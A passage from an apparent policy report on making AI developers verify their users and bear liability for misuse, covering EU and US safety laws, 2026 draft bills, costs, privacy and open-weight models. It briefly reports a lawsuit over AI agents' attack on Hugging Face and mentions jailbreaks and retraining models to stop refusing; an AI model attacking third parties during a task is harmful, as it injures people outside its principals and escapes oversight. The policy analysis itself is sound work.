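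Most researchers would face little friction, because they already need their institution's approval for grants and experiments. Universities also know far more about their staff than a software company does. American law already treats access to dangerous pathogens in a similar way. The government runs security checks on individuals, and laboratories control daily access.

However, an institution's approval offers little protection if the institution itself is the danger. The Soviet institutes in the Biopreparat programme would have vouched for their scientists. In the chikungunya case, the grant application placed the work at a military research institute, which would presumably have approved it too. Feldman and colleagues concede that well-resourced states could set up front institutions, and that careful insiders would be hard to catch. Their scheme is better suited to stopping a lone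 attacker with no laboratory.

Honest institutions may also be poor judges. For example, a university that depends on a professor's grants has a reason to approve the professor's requests. A biologist at a small college, or in a country whose universities the host doesn't know, may also struggle to get access to tools that colleagues elsewhere use every day.

The second tier relies on the same kind of screening that the paper calls inadequate. Feldman and colleagues reply that an imperfect signal is useful if all it has to do is prompt a human to look. That is reasonable, but a truly new design would raise no signal, leaving the institution's original judgement as the only protection.

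They also say that companies could adopt the scheme at once, without a new law. Because a company may hesitate to ban a user who can go to a competitor, they propose that hosts share lists of banned users. Such lists would stop banned users from switching hosts, but not honest users from choosing a host that asks fewer questions. A legal duty would address that problem more directly. Feldman and colleagues suggest that agencies could make research grants conditional on such checks, much as the new DNA policy does.

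### What safety laws already require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, promise to assess risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to adopt safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and further training. The code's examples include filtering training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Developers can choose among these, so one that wants to avoid user friction can rely on filters and refusals if it can show they are good enough.

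California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. As amended, New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for reports. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

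None of these three measures requires a developer to check who its users are. The American laws also have modest penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The hypothetical developer in the worked example would lose $65 million a year by imposing an identity check alone, so fines of this size would hardly change its decision.

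These laws may still make an existing check harder to abandon. If a developer states in its published plan that it vets everyone who uses its strongest hacking model, it has to keep doing so or openly change the plan. But that obligation also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the plan.

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

A liability law leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer but raises the price of choosing badly. How much it raises the price depends on whether victims can win. Leaving aside fines and reputation, the developer's share of the harm is roughly

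s = t × w × r

where t is the chance that a victim can trace the harm to the developer's model, w is the chance of then winning in court, and r is the fraction of the loss that the court awards. If victims trace one case in five, win half of those and recover everything, s is 10%.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, summarises a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A frontier developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, and victims would not need to prove that the model had a defect. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own". If this raised victims' chance of winning from 50% to 90%, the developer's share would rise to 18%, which is still too low for it to adopt the identity check. If victims could also trace 30% of cases instead of 20%, the share would reach 27%, enough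 to make the check worth its cost to the developer.

Tracing harm to its source therefore matters about as much as the legal standard, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own records. A developer that doesn't store conversations or know its users' names is harder to sue. Unless the law also requires companies to keep records, heavier liability could discourage the monitoring that helps catch attackers.

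A duty of care works differently, because the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. This is the developer's own calculation with s set to 100%. In the worked example, the check costs the developer $65 million, or $125 million if we include what departing users lose, and it averts $300 million of harm. By Hand's test, a developer that skipped it would be careless.

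But if 80% of the misuse would have moved to another model, the check averts only $60 million, and skipping it is reasonable. A court would have to guess what attackers would have done instead. The developer could also point out that none of its rivals checks identity, but that would not necessarily excuse it. Hand held in an earlier case, about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

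Liability can also lead a developer to adopt a check that mostly moves harm to other models, because the developer pays only for attacks traced to its own. If the share of harm it pays for rose to 25%, a check that stopped $300 million in harm through its model would save it $75 million. It would adopt the check even if $240 million of that harm still happened through other models.

Victims of misuse face a further obstacle because courts are often reluctant to blame a company for a third party's deliberate act unless the company could have foreseen it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). That attack involved no criminal customer, so a victory for California would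 help victims of misuse only if courts extended the reasoning to their cases.

### The American drafts of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would increase developers' liability or oblige them to manage risks.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Class AI systems as products, so that people can sue over a defective design or a missing warning | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
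| Trump America AI Act | Make developers liable for foreseeable harm; require age checks for all chatbot users | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days | Introduced in the House, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
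| Bill under negotiation in the Senate | Create a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models | Talks at a standstill, late September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |

These proposals differ in whom they protect. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. That child belongs to the customer's family, but a hospital whose computers are hacked has bought nothing from the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to the hospital's situation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill concerns harm caused by developers' AI agents and would help third parties sue.

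Victims might still find it hard to prove their case. Under the AI LEAD Act, someone who sues over a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. A victim of misuse might point to another company's better classifier, but an identity check would be harder to point to if no major developer required one of everybody. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would remove the need to show a feasible alternative where a design is "manifestly unreasonable".

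Blackburn's draft is also the only one in the table known to include a check on every chatbot user, and the check is meant to protect children. An age check that doesn't reveal the user's name, such as Yoti's, would not stop a banned adult from returning.

The Senate negotiations could have had the widest effect on misuse. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill under negotiation would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, so a weak federal duty could replace stronger state rules. Reuters added, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent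 Catastrophic Risks* (2026), that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, which wouldn't depend on a victim tracing harm to a developer.

The talks had stopped by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz said the two parties had not yet agreed on a bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). After winning both chambers in November, the Democrats began preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). They take control of Congress in January 2027.

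Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability, for both makers and users, when people misuse advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Criminal liability for users would work better alongside some form of identity check, because without one developers may not be able to tell the courts who the user was.

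### Small companies and large files

Universal rules tend to favour large companies, which can spread fixed costs over more customers. Suppose that $2 million of the identity check's $5 million annual cost is fixed. That is 0.1% of the hypothetical developer's $2 billion margin. For a newcomer with 50,000 users and a $10 million margin, it would be 20%. The newcomer could buy the document checks from a company such as Persona, but it would still need staff to decide whom to admit.

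Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Future of Life Institute's bill exempts start-ups, universities and ordinary software companies. But an attacker can use an exempt company's model. Basing the exemption on a model's capabilities instead of the company's revenue would leave a smaller gap, though it would also burden a small company that built a very capable model.

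KYC duties also create large stores of personal information. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that after the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. The firm presumes that Anthropic did this to comply. A duty to report suspicious users, modelled on banking, would go further. An AI company may see a person's medical worries, political opinions and unfinished thoughts, whereas a bank sees payments. American banks are barred from telling customers that they have reported them. Under the same rule, AI users could not correct a mistaken report because they would not know about it.

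Shared exclusion lists would make mistakes more harmful. A researcher wrongly banned by one company can now use another company's model, but if all the companies shared a list, the researcher could lose access to every major model. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each company, but a shared list would need a single appeals process whose decisions every company accepts.

Another risk is that companies will do only what the rule literally demands. Regulators punish banks for failing to file reports but seldom for filing useless ones, so banks have good reason to report too much. An AI company could similarly collect a passport from everyone and never notice that hundreds of accounts appear to be run by one person. A regulator could guard against this by testing results, for example trying to open accounts with false papers, much as Esvelt's team tested DNA suppliers. Sentinel Bio's goal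 of 90% success in realistic tests follows the same principle.

### Foreign and open-weight models

American rules would only partly reach foreign developers. The government could bar foreign companies that do not check their customers from selling access in the United States, and payment firms could help enforce the ban. But a victim who won damages from a Chinese developer might never collect them. If American developers faced heavy liability and Chinese ones did not, some misusers and some honest customers would probably move to Chinese models.

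For open-weight models, a KYC duty could cover the companies that host them but not people who run them on their own computers. Feldman and colleagues accept this and conclude that biological AI tools "must not be made open source" if their scheme is to work. Under their proposal, university laboratories that now give their models away would have to host them and vet users, or find someone else to do it.

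Strict liability could have a similar effect without an explicit ban. An American developer that published a model's weights would be liable for harm from every later copy, including copies that someone had retrained not to refuse requests. It could not monitor or withdraw those copies, so its main ways to reduce the risk would be filtering the training data and testing the model before release. If the model was still dangerous after filtering, the safest choice would be not to publish it.
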